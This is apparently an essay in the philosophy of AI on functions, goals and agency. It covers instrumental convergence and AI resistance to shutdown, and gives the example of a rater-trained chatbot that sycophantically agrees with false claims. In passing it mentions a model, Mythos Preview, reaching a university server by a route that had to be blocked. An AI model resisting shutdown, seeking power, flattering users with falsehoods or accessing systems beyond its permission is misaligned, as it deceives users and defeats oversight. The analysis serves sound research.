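*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* starts from the fact that AI systems, unlike frogs, are made by people for their own purposes. An AI system has a deployment function to do X if people "design, deploy, or use it to X". A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the deployment function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.

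The parts get their functions from the system's function. If the system's function is G, a part that contributes to G by doing F has the function of doing F. This definition does not require anyone to have beliefs about the part, so it conflicts with the opening premise of Hurshman's argument.

The abstract defends this with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Modern researchers found that certain minerals in the concrete form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have thought about such structures. Even so, according to the abstract, the minerals had the function of forming them, because that is how the concrete did what the Romans wanted it for. The minerals grew inside the concrete through reactions between water and rock, rather than being measured out by a builder. This makes the comparison better than it may look at first,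 since circuits form in much the same way during training.

Someone on Hurshman's side could reply that the minerals only explain why the concrete lasts. On Cummins's theory, the same is true of any part with a causal role, and having that role doesn't set a standard for the part to meet. According to the abstract, the standard comes from the concrete as a whole, which is supposed to withstand seawater. A mineral that stops helping it do so has therefore malfunctioned, whereas for Cummins it would only have changed its role.

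Misrepresentation works in the same way. Suppose a chatbot answers history questions using a circuit that carries information about which of two events happened earlier. If the circuit gets the order of two battles wrong, it fails to make its contribution to a correct answer, and under the abstract's account it misrepresents the order.

This works well for a part that usually helps and sometimes fails, but it is harder to apply to a part that never helps. Read literally, the definition gives a part a function only if it contributes, which is also why Cummins could not say that a broken brake was malfunctioning. The abstract uses the phrase "characteristic contribution", so one has to know what parts of that type normally do. Concrete in one harbour can be compared with concrete in others, but every copy of a language model's weights contains the same circuit, so the circuit can only be compared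 with its own behaviour on other questions.

The definition also counts any user's purposes. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails uses it "to X" as much as anyone does, so the chatbot acquires the function of writing them. A circuit that makes it refuse would then be malfunctioning, though nobody who builds chatbots would want to repair it. The account needs a way to rank the uses that a company offers and stands behind above the uses that people find for themselves. As with the screwdriver and the tin of paint, that ranking will have to come from something other than use.

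### A chatbot that agrees too much

The two accounts can imply opposite conclusions about the same circuit. Suppose a company trains a chatbot with human raters. In 100 of the exchanges they judge, the user has stated a view on a question of fact, and the raters compare an answer that agrees with the user and one that does not. In 70 of these the user is right, and the raters prefer the answer that agrees. In the other 30 the user is wrong. The raters notice the error in 10 of those cases and prefer the correction, but in the other 20 they prefer the answer that agrees, because it reads pleasantly and they have no time to check.

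A chatbot that always agreed with the user would win 90 of these comparisons, compared with 80 for one that always gave the true answer. So training strengthens a circuit that detects the user's opinion and pushes the answer towards it. The company then sells the chatbot to public libraries to answer factual questions. When a reader asks it to confirm that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it wrongly says yes.

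If functions come from training history, the circuit has worked properly, because training kept it for producing agreement and it has done so again. If functions come from deployment, something has malfunctioned, because the libraries use the chatbot to give people correct answers and the circuit made it give a wrong one.

On the deployment account, it is not obvious that the circuit itself malfunctions. When the reader is right, agreeing gives a correct answer, so one could say that the circuit contributes to accuracy by passing on what readers already know, and that it failed to do so in the case of Sydney. But if readers who state an opinion were nearly always wrong, the circuit would contribute nothing to accuracy and so would have no deployment function. It would be more like sand in a gearbox, which makes the gearbox malfunction but does not itself malfunction.

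The company may have told its raters to put truthfulness first. On the training account, Coelho Mollo and Millière would then say that the chatbot has a function of making true statements, and that it failed to perform it. The circuit could still have succeeded, but only if the chatbot's function comes from the written norms while the circuit's comes from the rankings. A theory based on what training actually reinforced cannot easily give the instructions priority over the rankings.

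The rankings also do not fully settle what the circuit was kept for. In the 90 comparisons that the agreeing response won, agreeing was also what pleased the raters, so the circuit could have been kept for either. The difference would show if a user asked the chatbot to point out mistakes, because a circuit that produces agreement would still agree, while one that produces whatever raters like might offer a correction.

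The circuit cannot be restored to working order, because no earlier version of it promoted accuracy and no other copy of the chatbot has one that does. An engineer who hears that it has malfunctioned may still look for damage to repair. The engineer can disable the circuit by setting its output to zero, and this may help. But if the company trains the next version with the same raters and instructions, the raters will again favor agreement by 90 comparisons to 80. Training will probably produce another such circuit, perhaps among neurons that nobody is watching. A lasting repair has to change the ratings, for example by paying raters to look things up.

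The training history therefore helps to explain why the fault exists and whether it will return. It doesn't help us decide when the repair is finished, because a chatbot that corrects its users has got worse by the standard of that history. The number of correct answers is the better test, because it follows from the libraries' purpose. It differs from the amount of agreement, since a chatbot that contradicted every library reader would be wrong 70 times in 100 if those readers are right as often as the users in training were.

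The conference abstract argues for deployment functions partly because people who study the insides of AI models have "largely ahistorical" concerns. They want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build models that serve people better, and the abstract argues that this requires knowing how parts contribute to present tasks. The argument is right about judging the chatbot's answers but less convincing about predicting failures, because someone who knows how the raters worked can guess that the chatbot will be least reliable where a false claim is pleasant to hear and slow to check, and can test it on such questions before any library uses it.

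Ferrario treats retraining as part of the nature of AI systems, and holds that a system remains the same one as long as it keeps its technical function and compatible levels of trustworthiness. By that criterion, the company could change every weight in the chatbot and still call the result a repair instead of a replacement.

### What "designed" means for a trained thing

Something can be designed in the sense that someone wanted it for a purpose, or in the sense that someone worked out its parts. A bridge is designed in both senses. Breeders, drug companies and some electronics researchers have long produced things that are designed only in the first sense.

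Belgian Blue cattle carry far more muscle than most breeds because farmers spent decades breeding from the most muscular animals. Geneticists didn't trace the muscle to a fault in a single gene until 1997. The gene normally makes myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth. The farmers had no beliefs about this gene, so Hurshman's argument applies to it as well as to a neuron. Judged by natural selection, the gene is supposed to limit muscle and fails to. But the breed carries the faulty version because it fails. Whether the gene is broken therefore depends on whether one goes by natural selection or by the farmers' breeding, much as with the agreeable circuit. The muscle also makes calving so difficult that vets deliver most of the calves by caesarean, an effect that no farmer was breeding for.

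A language model is in one respect more completely an artifact than a cow is, because nothing in it has an older function for training to override. Cows had hearts that pumped blood long before anyone bred them, and those hearts still benefit the cow as well as the farmer. A network's weights, by contrast, were random numbers until people began to train it.

Drug companies often find drugs by screening, which means testing thousands of compounds on cells or animals and keeping those with the desired effect. Ezetimibe went on sale in the United States in 2002, two years before researchers identified the protein it acts on. Its function was clear throughout, because doctors prescribed it to lower cholesterol and it did. In such a search, people mainly design the test. A compound passes by doing what the test measures, and its other effects have to be discovered later, in clinical trials or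 in patients.

Evolved circuits are the closest comparison to trained networks. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a program to search for a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one, on a chip whose connections software can rewrite. The program tried random arrangements, scored them, and produced new ones by recombining and altering the best. After several thousand generations the chip could do the task, using fewer than 40 of its logic cells. According to the circuit diagram, some of these cells had no connection that could affect the output, yet the chip did worse when Thompson disabled them. The arrangement also worked less well on a different area of the same chip, because it relied on physical quirks of the cells it had evolved on.

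Thompson had no intentions for those odd cells, but they have a function under both replies to Hurshman. The search kept them because they helped to tell the tones apart, which was also what Thompson wanted the chip to do. The replies lead to different conclusions only when the test that shaped a thing differs from the job people give it. This is common with language models, because a company trains one set of weights and other people then use it for thousands of jobs.

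Calling a trained network "designed" is fair if it means that people chose the purpose and the test, but misleading if it suggests that somebody has a blueprint of the parts. An engineer who expects one will look for the place where the chatbot departs from a blueprint that doesn't exist.

### What finding the parts adds

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of trained networks do. Their results are relevant to Hurshman's second premise because they give engineers beliefs that nobody held about those parts when the network was trained.

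Much of this work has assumed that single neurons make poor parts, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that describe a layer's activity using a few active features from a very large set, hoping each feature would represent one thing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders are not always necessary, because neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, gave equally sparse descriptions. They then traced circuits through the neurons themselves by calculating how much each one contributes to an output.

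A neuron may even acquire an intended function if an engineer learns what it does. Suppose the chatbot company discovers a circuit that compares the user's claim with what the model has learned about the subject, tests it, and decides to keep this version of the chatbot because of that circuit. The company now has a justified belief about the circuit and has deliberately chosen it for what it does, which is most of what the ICE theory requires. A discovery that nobody acts on would not have this effect. Hurshman's conclusion can therefore be true of a part when the company finishes training and false a year later, although the weights have not changed.

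However, interpretability research directly identifies only causal roles. Finding that a circuit pushes answers towards the user's opinion doesn't establish whether the circuit is supposed to do that. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) holds that one has to decompose a deep neural network into its components to assess whether it fulfils its function. This is too strong for the system as a whole, since a user can discover a chatbot's factual errors by asking it questions. Decomposition is necessary to find out which component is responsible for an error and what else that component does.

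Researchers need more than the finished weights to find out what training kept a circuit for. They can look at copies of the weights saved during training and see whether the circuit grew when raters began to reward agreement. A better test is to repeat the training with raters who check the facts and see whether the circuit still forms. Usually only the company that trained the model can run either test. The circuit's deployment function is easier to investigate. An engineer can switch the circuit off, ask the chatbot a few hundred library questions, and count the correct answers separately for readers who were right and readers who were wrong.

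The experiment also guards against mislabeling the circuit, because switching it off shows which answers change, whatever the circuit is called. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the internal states of language models may not match human concepts, because the models learned under such different pressures. A circuit that researchers label "agreement" might really respond to a mixture of a confident tone, a long message and a question worded to get a yes. A repair based on the label would then fail for a reader who is wrong but hesitant.

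## What it is for a system to have a goal

The circuit that made the chatbot agree with library readers may have had a function, but we wouldn't say it was trying to please them, just as we wouldn't say a heart wants to pump blood. A system has an outcome as its goal if it acts as it does because its actions lead to that outcome, and would act differently if they no longer did. A commuter who walks to the station to catch a train has a goal in this sense, because she would stay at home if she knew the trains weren't running.

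If an agent is a system whose goals explain its behaviour, it is unclear whether a thermostat counts as one. Some of the definitions researchers have proposed are based only on how a system behaves. Others are based on what it would do if the world were different, or on how it came to behave as it does. These definitions classify some systems differently, including ones that matter a great deal in AI safety, such as neural networks that no longer learn after training.

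### Goals as the better explanation

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. The device description is a list of reactions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". The agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action towards it. The observer starts by giving the two descriptions equal odds, and Bayes' rule then gives

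P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent model gives to the observed behaviour, averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is the probability that the device model gives to it, averaged over the possible reactions.

The test used a grid in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal. A device in this world reacts only to its own last move and the contents of the cell ahead.

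Suppose the triangle makes eight moves, and each is the single best move towards the red balloon. The observer doesn't know how reliably an agent would choose the best move, so the formula averages the probability of eight best moves over every reliability from 0 to 1, which gives 1/9. The goal could have been any of the four balloons, so red gets a weight of 1/4, and M_g is 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36, or about 0.028. The other goals add a little, since an agent heading for the blue balloon might have taken the same route by mistake.

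M_d depends on the route. For each situation that the triangle meets, one calculates

(A − 1)! × (n_1! × n_2! × … × n_A!) / (n + A − 1)!

and multiplies the results. A is the number of possible actions, here four, n is the number of times the triangle met the situation, and n_1 to n_A are the numbers of times it responded with each action. If the triangle was already moving up and goes straight up past eight empty cells, it meets one situation eight times and always responds in the same way. M_d is then 3! × 8!/11! = 6/990, or about 0.006, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 82%.

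Now suppose the route is up, up, left, left, up, up, left, left, again starting after a move up and always with an empty cell ahead. (For each move to be the only best one, there must be dead ends at the corners.) After a move up, the triangle goes up three times and left twice. After a move left, it goes left twice and up once. So

M_d = (3! × 3! × 2!/8!) × (3! × 2! × 1!/6!) = 1/560 × 1/60 = 1/33,600

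and the probability of an agent rises to about 99.9%. A list of reactions can't explain why the triangle sometimes turns and sometimes goes straight on in the same situation, whereas the red balloon explains every move.

The first result is much less secure than the second. If the observer allowed for a hundred possible goals instead of four, M_g would fall to 1/900. The straight route would then give a probability of about 15%, while the winding one would still give 97%. The device model also has to learn from scratch that things tend to keep moving in the same direction, so with four goals, a hockey puck that slid twenty cells straight to a balloon would have a 95% probability of being an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence because they regard agency as relative to what the observer knows. An observer who knows about pucks would start with a better device model.

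Their own trials produced mostly sensible results. Their method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and did the same for one that turned whenever it met a wall, though people might say that it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even an inefficient route there was unlikely without a goal. A triangle that set off for one balloon and then headed for another counted as an agent only after the researchers let the model include changes of goal.

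### Goals as what would change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises the method of Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is then perfect for stopping the water, but it isn't there in order to stop it. The paper adds that the method cannot work when a system makes a single choice between two options, because the description of that choice is already too short for a goal to shorten it.

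By one definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go three times in four, and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, it finds the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the mouse will start going left. The mouse will also change direction if the ice gets so slippery that it usually slides the wrong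 way.

Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Getting cheese is the goal because the mouse's choices depend on it even though it leads to nothing further in this small world.

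The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. A commuter who hasn't heard that the trains have stopped will still walk to the station, but that doesn't mean she has no goal. This condition matters a lot for machines. If an engineer secretly replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat by itself is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

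They take the same view of most networks trained by reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished network generally doesn't count as one, because its weights no longer change. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

### Goals as the product of a history

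Whether a system has goals depends on how it learned, according to the account that gives AlexNet a function but no goals. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that agents learn to act on internal states because those states carry information about the world. For example, a bird learns to peck when it sees red pellets, because pecking at them has brought it food. But AlexNet learned to label pictures in much the same way, so Dretske's theory makes it an agent too. Butlin finds this unacceptable and adds the condition that the learning must be sensitive to how the system's outputs affect what happens to it later.

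Butlin's example of a system that meets this condition is DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari games. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward to expect in total after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

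For example, a game might have a key that scores nothing but opens a door worth 10 points. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by the whole error. The first time it plays, the error for picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the error for opening the door is 10. The second time, the error for the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. From then on, the program picks up the key because it leads to the door's points. AlexNet's training could not have this effect, because the label AlexNet gives one picture does not affect which picture comes next.

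Butlin therefore assigns functions to the parts or features that learning kept, but assigns goals only to whole systems that produce their outputs because those outputs help bring about later reward. A system can have parts with functions without having goals, although any system with goals has some such parts.

Under this definition, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmers isn't an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything. This rules out Dennett's chess computer, however well the intentional stance predicted its moves.

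Butlin also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about networks that have finished training. Butlin holds that a network that learned by reinforcement remains an agent after its weights are frozen, because its actions still come from the right kind of history. A network that merely learned to copy those actions is not an agent, even if the two always behave alike.

This view is hard to accept as a guide to danger, because an exact copy of a harmful agent would do just as much harm. But in practice copies are never exact, and the history helps predict where they will differ from the original. The original learned from the results of its actions, while the copy learned from examples of what the original did in certain situations. If the examples leave out a situation, the copy may do something there that achieves nothing.

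### Goals as optional descriptions

Some researchers doubt that behaviour separates agents from other things. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) belongs to an "as-if" programme, which asks when we can treat a system as if it were an agent and leaves open whether a true agent needs anything more. The paper pairs the system with an imagined environment, which represents its beliefs, and with an event that counts as success. This description is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of success at least once.

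They show that every system has at least one permissible description. They also prove that for any deterministic behaviour, meaning one that involves no chance, there is a hypothetical environment in which it is the only optimal behaviour, because any departure from it guarantees failure. Even a stone lying on a beach can therefore be described as perfectly rational, if we assume it believes that it must not move.

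McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour. They name the work of Orseau and colleagues as one attempt that has to overcome it. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs and also questions whether one can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

The theorem shows that optimal behaviour alone is not evidence of agency. It is a weaker objection to the balloon calculation, because Orseau and colleagues already hold that every system can be described both ways and ask which description works better. "Make exactly these eight moves" isn't one of their four goals. A more general version of their method allows any goal that a computer program could specify, but gives less weight to goals with longer descriptions. Describing the moves as a goal takes about as much space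 as describing them as reactions, so the agent description has no advantage. McGregor and colleagues agree that such trivial readings are rarely useful, and they count it as a limitation that their framework cannot yet be used to tell which readings are better.

### Five test cases

The definitions agree best about the stone and worst about a network that copies an agent.

| | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Butlin | McGregor and colleagues |
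|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Device | Not an agent | Not an agent | Can be read as an agent, but only trivially |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Agent only together with its designers | Not an agent | Can be read as an agent |
| AlphaGo's policy network | Agent | Agent only together with its training | Agent, if it learned from winning and losing | Can be read as an agent |
| Image classifier | Depends on what the observer knows | Agent only together with its training | Not an agent | Can be read as an agent |
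| Copy of an agent | Agent | Agent only together with the process that made it | Not an agent | Can be read as an agent |

Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because the rule "heat the room when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

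The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, chose moves from the current board position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would list an enormous number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. For Butlin, whether the network had this goal depends on the version. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, which in Butlin's view made it a copy of agents. DeepMind then improved it by rewarding it for winning games, which gave it the kind of history Butlin thinks a goal requires. An opponent could reasonably treat both versions as wanting to win.

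The image classifier is a harder case for Orseau and colleagues' account, and they don't discuss image classifiers. "It wants to label pictures correctly" is also short, but it helps only an observer who already knows the correct labels. The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a panda. An observer who doesn't know the correct labels would need a description of the goal about as long as a description of the classifier.

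Kenton and colleagues' definition includes classifiers more readily than Butlin's does. If engineers swapped the labels for cats and pandas, training would produce a classifier that swapped its answers, so the training process adapts even though the finished classifier doesn't.

Kenton and colleagues ask the most useful of these questions for safety. An engineer who blocks the route that Mythos Preview took into the university's server needs to know whether the model would look for another. Seeing it succeed once and knowing that it learned by reinforcement are both evidence, but neither settles the question. The "as-if" programme is a useful warning that some goal will always fit a system's past behaviour, so a goal explains little unless it also predicts what the system will do next.

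### A dog and a guard

A thing can have both a function and a goal. An airport detection dog's function is to find drugs, because the customs service trained it and uses it for that. Its goal is the tennis ball it gets for sitting beside a suitcase with drugs in it. If the handlers began giving it the ball for barking, it would soon bark instead.

Suppose a careless handler starts giving the dog the ball whenever it sits. The dog will begin sitting beside clean suitcases, so it will perform its function badly while achieving its goal of getting the ball more often than before. A different dog may lose its sense of smell after an infection. It will want the ball as much as ever and search just as hard, but changing the rewards won't help it find anything.

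A warehouse night guard's function is to keep thieves out, and it belongs to the post, so it passes to the next guard when one leaves. Goals such as earning a wage or finishing a novel before morning belong to the individual guard. A guard can also understand the function and adopt it as a goal, unlike a drug-detection dog, which knows nothing about drug laws. A conscientious guard and one who cares only about the wage behave alike on a night when every window is intact. If they notice a broken window off the patrol route, the conscientious guard will check it, but the other may walk past.

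Butlin describes having a goal and having a function as "two different ways to be subject to norms". A company that replaces one AI model with another gives the new model the old one's deployment function, as the warehouse does. Whatever goals the new model has will come from its own training, and they may not match that function.

### What an agent intends

Even a system with a known goal causes many outcomes it wasn't aiming at. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a way to tell which outcomes an agent intended. In their basic definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome o by an action a if another action a′ would have been just as good for the agent, had a′ also been guaranteed to cause o.

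In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If he were guaranteed the money even without a fire, he would have no reason to light one, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn whatever he did, he would still want to light the fire for the money, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. This notion of intent matches what lawyers call direct intent. A broader legal notion, indirect intent, also includes side effects that were almost certain.

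The definition needs refining when an agent has several reasons for an action. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough on its own. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes such that, if Alice were guaranteed all of them whether or not she gave, not giving would be just as good for her. The set includes all three of her reasons but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

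What the agent believes also matters. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over.

A machine's beliefs are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues add a purely behavioural test, which guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did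 change its route.

They show that this test matches the belief-based definition if the agent always makes the best choice, however the researchers change its situation, and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly. The further they are from meeting them, the less a change in behaviour reveals about intention, because a system may also change its behaviour out of confusion.

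### Why different goals may need the same means

Under this definition, an agent also intends the means to its goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee. To succeed, it has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. If the robot resists being switched off, but would not have resisted had the coffee been sure to arrive anyway, then it intended to stay on.

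The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, makes the same argument about a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. An earlier page on the same website, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), adds that the robot needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors. It might also copy itself and spread the copies out, so that losing one would matter less.

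This argument applies beyond chess, and Bostrom (2012) generalised it as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones because these help with almost any goal. Staying switched on might be one of these intermediate goals. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets a machine choose among nine others. If its goals rank the ten outcomes in a random order, it will prefer being off only one time in ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a much more general mathematical treatment of this idea in 2021.

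Nobody picks an AI system's goals at random, and a means can be useful without being worth its downsides. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

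Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Omohundro's chess robot is alarming because chess is its only goal. Even if power would help an AI system achieve some of its goals, one still has to show that its other goals are too weak to stop it from seizing power.

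Self-preservation raises the same difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) points out that a catastrophe would interfere with many final goals, so an agent with those goals might prefer to be switched off before causing one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly selected desires would choose. He found some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's own desires, but these are milder than a general drive for power.

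Some of the strongest results about shutdown also depend on what kind of preferences an agent has. Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its off button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when he asks. The dog would rather eat it, but apparently that preference changes once he has asked it to stop. A machine with similar preferences would let people switch it off. However, it might still learn to avoid being asked, just as an obedient dog may learn to eat such things out of earshot.

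Thorstad's objections are convincing against the claim that almost any goal leads to catastrophe. They are less reassuring about ordinary accidents, because a system can cause trouble without wanting control of the world if it values finishing its task slightly more than stopping when asked. How many systems are like that depends on what training produces, which we can't learn from the argument from usefulness.

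### The same tendencies in an artifact

We can explain the coffee robot without first assuming that it is an agent. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats AI systems as complex artifacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use. It relies on Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Bricks, for example, are necessary only if there is to be a house, and a bed has to be stable and roughly flat because people want to sleep on it. In the same way, if people give a machine a long task in a place where resources are scarce, getting resources may become necessary for the task, even though nobody asked the machine to get them.

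Fourie contrasts this with accidents. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market and happens to meet someone who owes him money, though neither came for that purpose. An AI system's training, a user's request and a fault in the network may similarly combine to produce something that looks like a plan to get resources, even though the task didn't require it.

Fourie concludes from this that instrumental goals are "not bugs". Some follow from the ends that people impose, and nobody can foresee every accident, so people should manage these goals instead of expecting to eliminate them. One suggestion is to shorten the period over which a system plans, so that it has less need to gather resources or preserve itself.

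The comparison with bricks leaves out the builder, who has to get the bricks that the house needs. An ordinary coffee machine needs electricity but does nothing to stop people from unplugging it. Hypothetical necessity explains why the robot must stay on to make coffee. Explaining why it acts to stay on also requires something that selects actions for their consequences, which is what the definitions of agency were meant to identify. Fourie mentions training and learned policies, but these have the same role in his explanation as goals have in Omohundro's.

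A predictable tendency can still be a defect. A tall, narrow car may roll over on sharp bends because of its shape, and the manufacturer can still be at fault for building it that way. Similarly, if a coffee robot is supposed to switch off when asked, one that resists is not doing what it should, even if the resistance follows naturally from its task.

The two readings mostly predict the same things. Both imply that longer tasks and scarcer resources should make these tendencies stronger, and that shorter planning periods should make them weaker. Both also imply that the robot should stop resisting shutdown if someone convinces it that a second robot will deliver the coffee, because staying on would no longer help it do anything it is there to do.

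If the robot still resists, there are at least two possible explanations. It may have come to value staying on for its own sake, a final goal that nobody meant to give it. Or the resistance may be one of Fourie's accidents. Perhaps the robot learned to back away from moving objects to avoid spilling anything, so it also backs away from a hand reaching for its switch. The two explanations predict different behavior. A robot that backs away from hands will also back away from someone who comes to wipe it clean, and it will do nothing to protect a switch on the other side of the room. A robot that wants to stay on will let itself be wiped and try to keep people away from the switch.

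## Whether today's language models have goals

Researchers can put a language model through the same kind of test as the imaginary coffee robot. They give it a target, change the obstacles, and see whether it adapts its behaviour. They can also look inside the model while it works, which helps when two different goals would lead to the same behaviour.

### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through mazes. This fairly small OpenAI model is free for anyone to download, so outsiders can inspect its inner workings. Each maze was a square grid between 7 and 15 cells wide. The model received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell, and reasoned in words before choosing one step up, down, left or right.

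On grids without obstacles, every step the model took was on a shortest path to the goal, but in the densest mazes only 67% of its steps were. Rotating a maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as always trying "up" first.

In another set of mazes, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model picked up the key in only 17% of runs, but 75% of its steps off the shortest path took it towards the key.

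This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues proposed for intention. A model that wanted the key for its own sake would have kept fetching it, so the fall from 100% to 17% suggests that the key was mostly a means of getting through the door. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the remaining 17% occurs because the model has learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and its instructions don't always override that association. In a third maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs, whereas an indifferent model would do so in about half. An observer might conclude that the model likes keys or that it cares only about the exit, depending on which mazes they saw.

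Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, which are small separate networks that extract one kind of information from a model's internal activity. Using activity from just before the model started reasoning, one probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the cells. It was poor at identifying walls, but on average it placed the goal and the model's own position within two cells of their true locations. Another probe was trained to detect plans using activity from just after the reasoning. It predicted the next step correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted five steps in a row correctly about 7% of the time at best, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

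Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to check whether the model's wrong steps made sense in the maze as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one. Some of those matches must be luck, since two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid. The comparison is still useful because a model that heads straight for the wrong cell may have a goal but an inaccurate map of the maze.

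A probe can also find information that the model never uses. When Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze whose goal was elsewhere, its choices changed only if they did this at every layer at once. The model contains the map, but they have not shown that the map guides its choices.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues found stronger evidence of steering in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (November 2026). They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, programs to write in several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, whose output represented the next step. When the researchers fed this output back into the model, it could describe the step in English three tokens before it began writing the code, and it was correct over 90% of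 the time. They also copied the output from a half-written Python program into a C++ program, and the model carried out the same step in C++ in about 87% of trials. The two languages need different code for a palindrome check, so the heads must have represented what to do and not just which tokens to write.

The model also keeps track of its task outside these heads. When the researchers blocked them from attending to the instructions, performance stayed largely intact, and it dropped sharply only once 250 heads were blocked. The sub-goals also came from a list in the prompt. Working around deliberately placed obstacles is the behaviour that worries safety engineers most, and Sen Sharma and colleagues add that models of this size do not do it reliably.

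### Ability and effort

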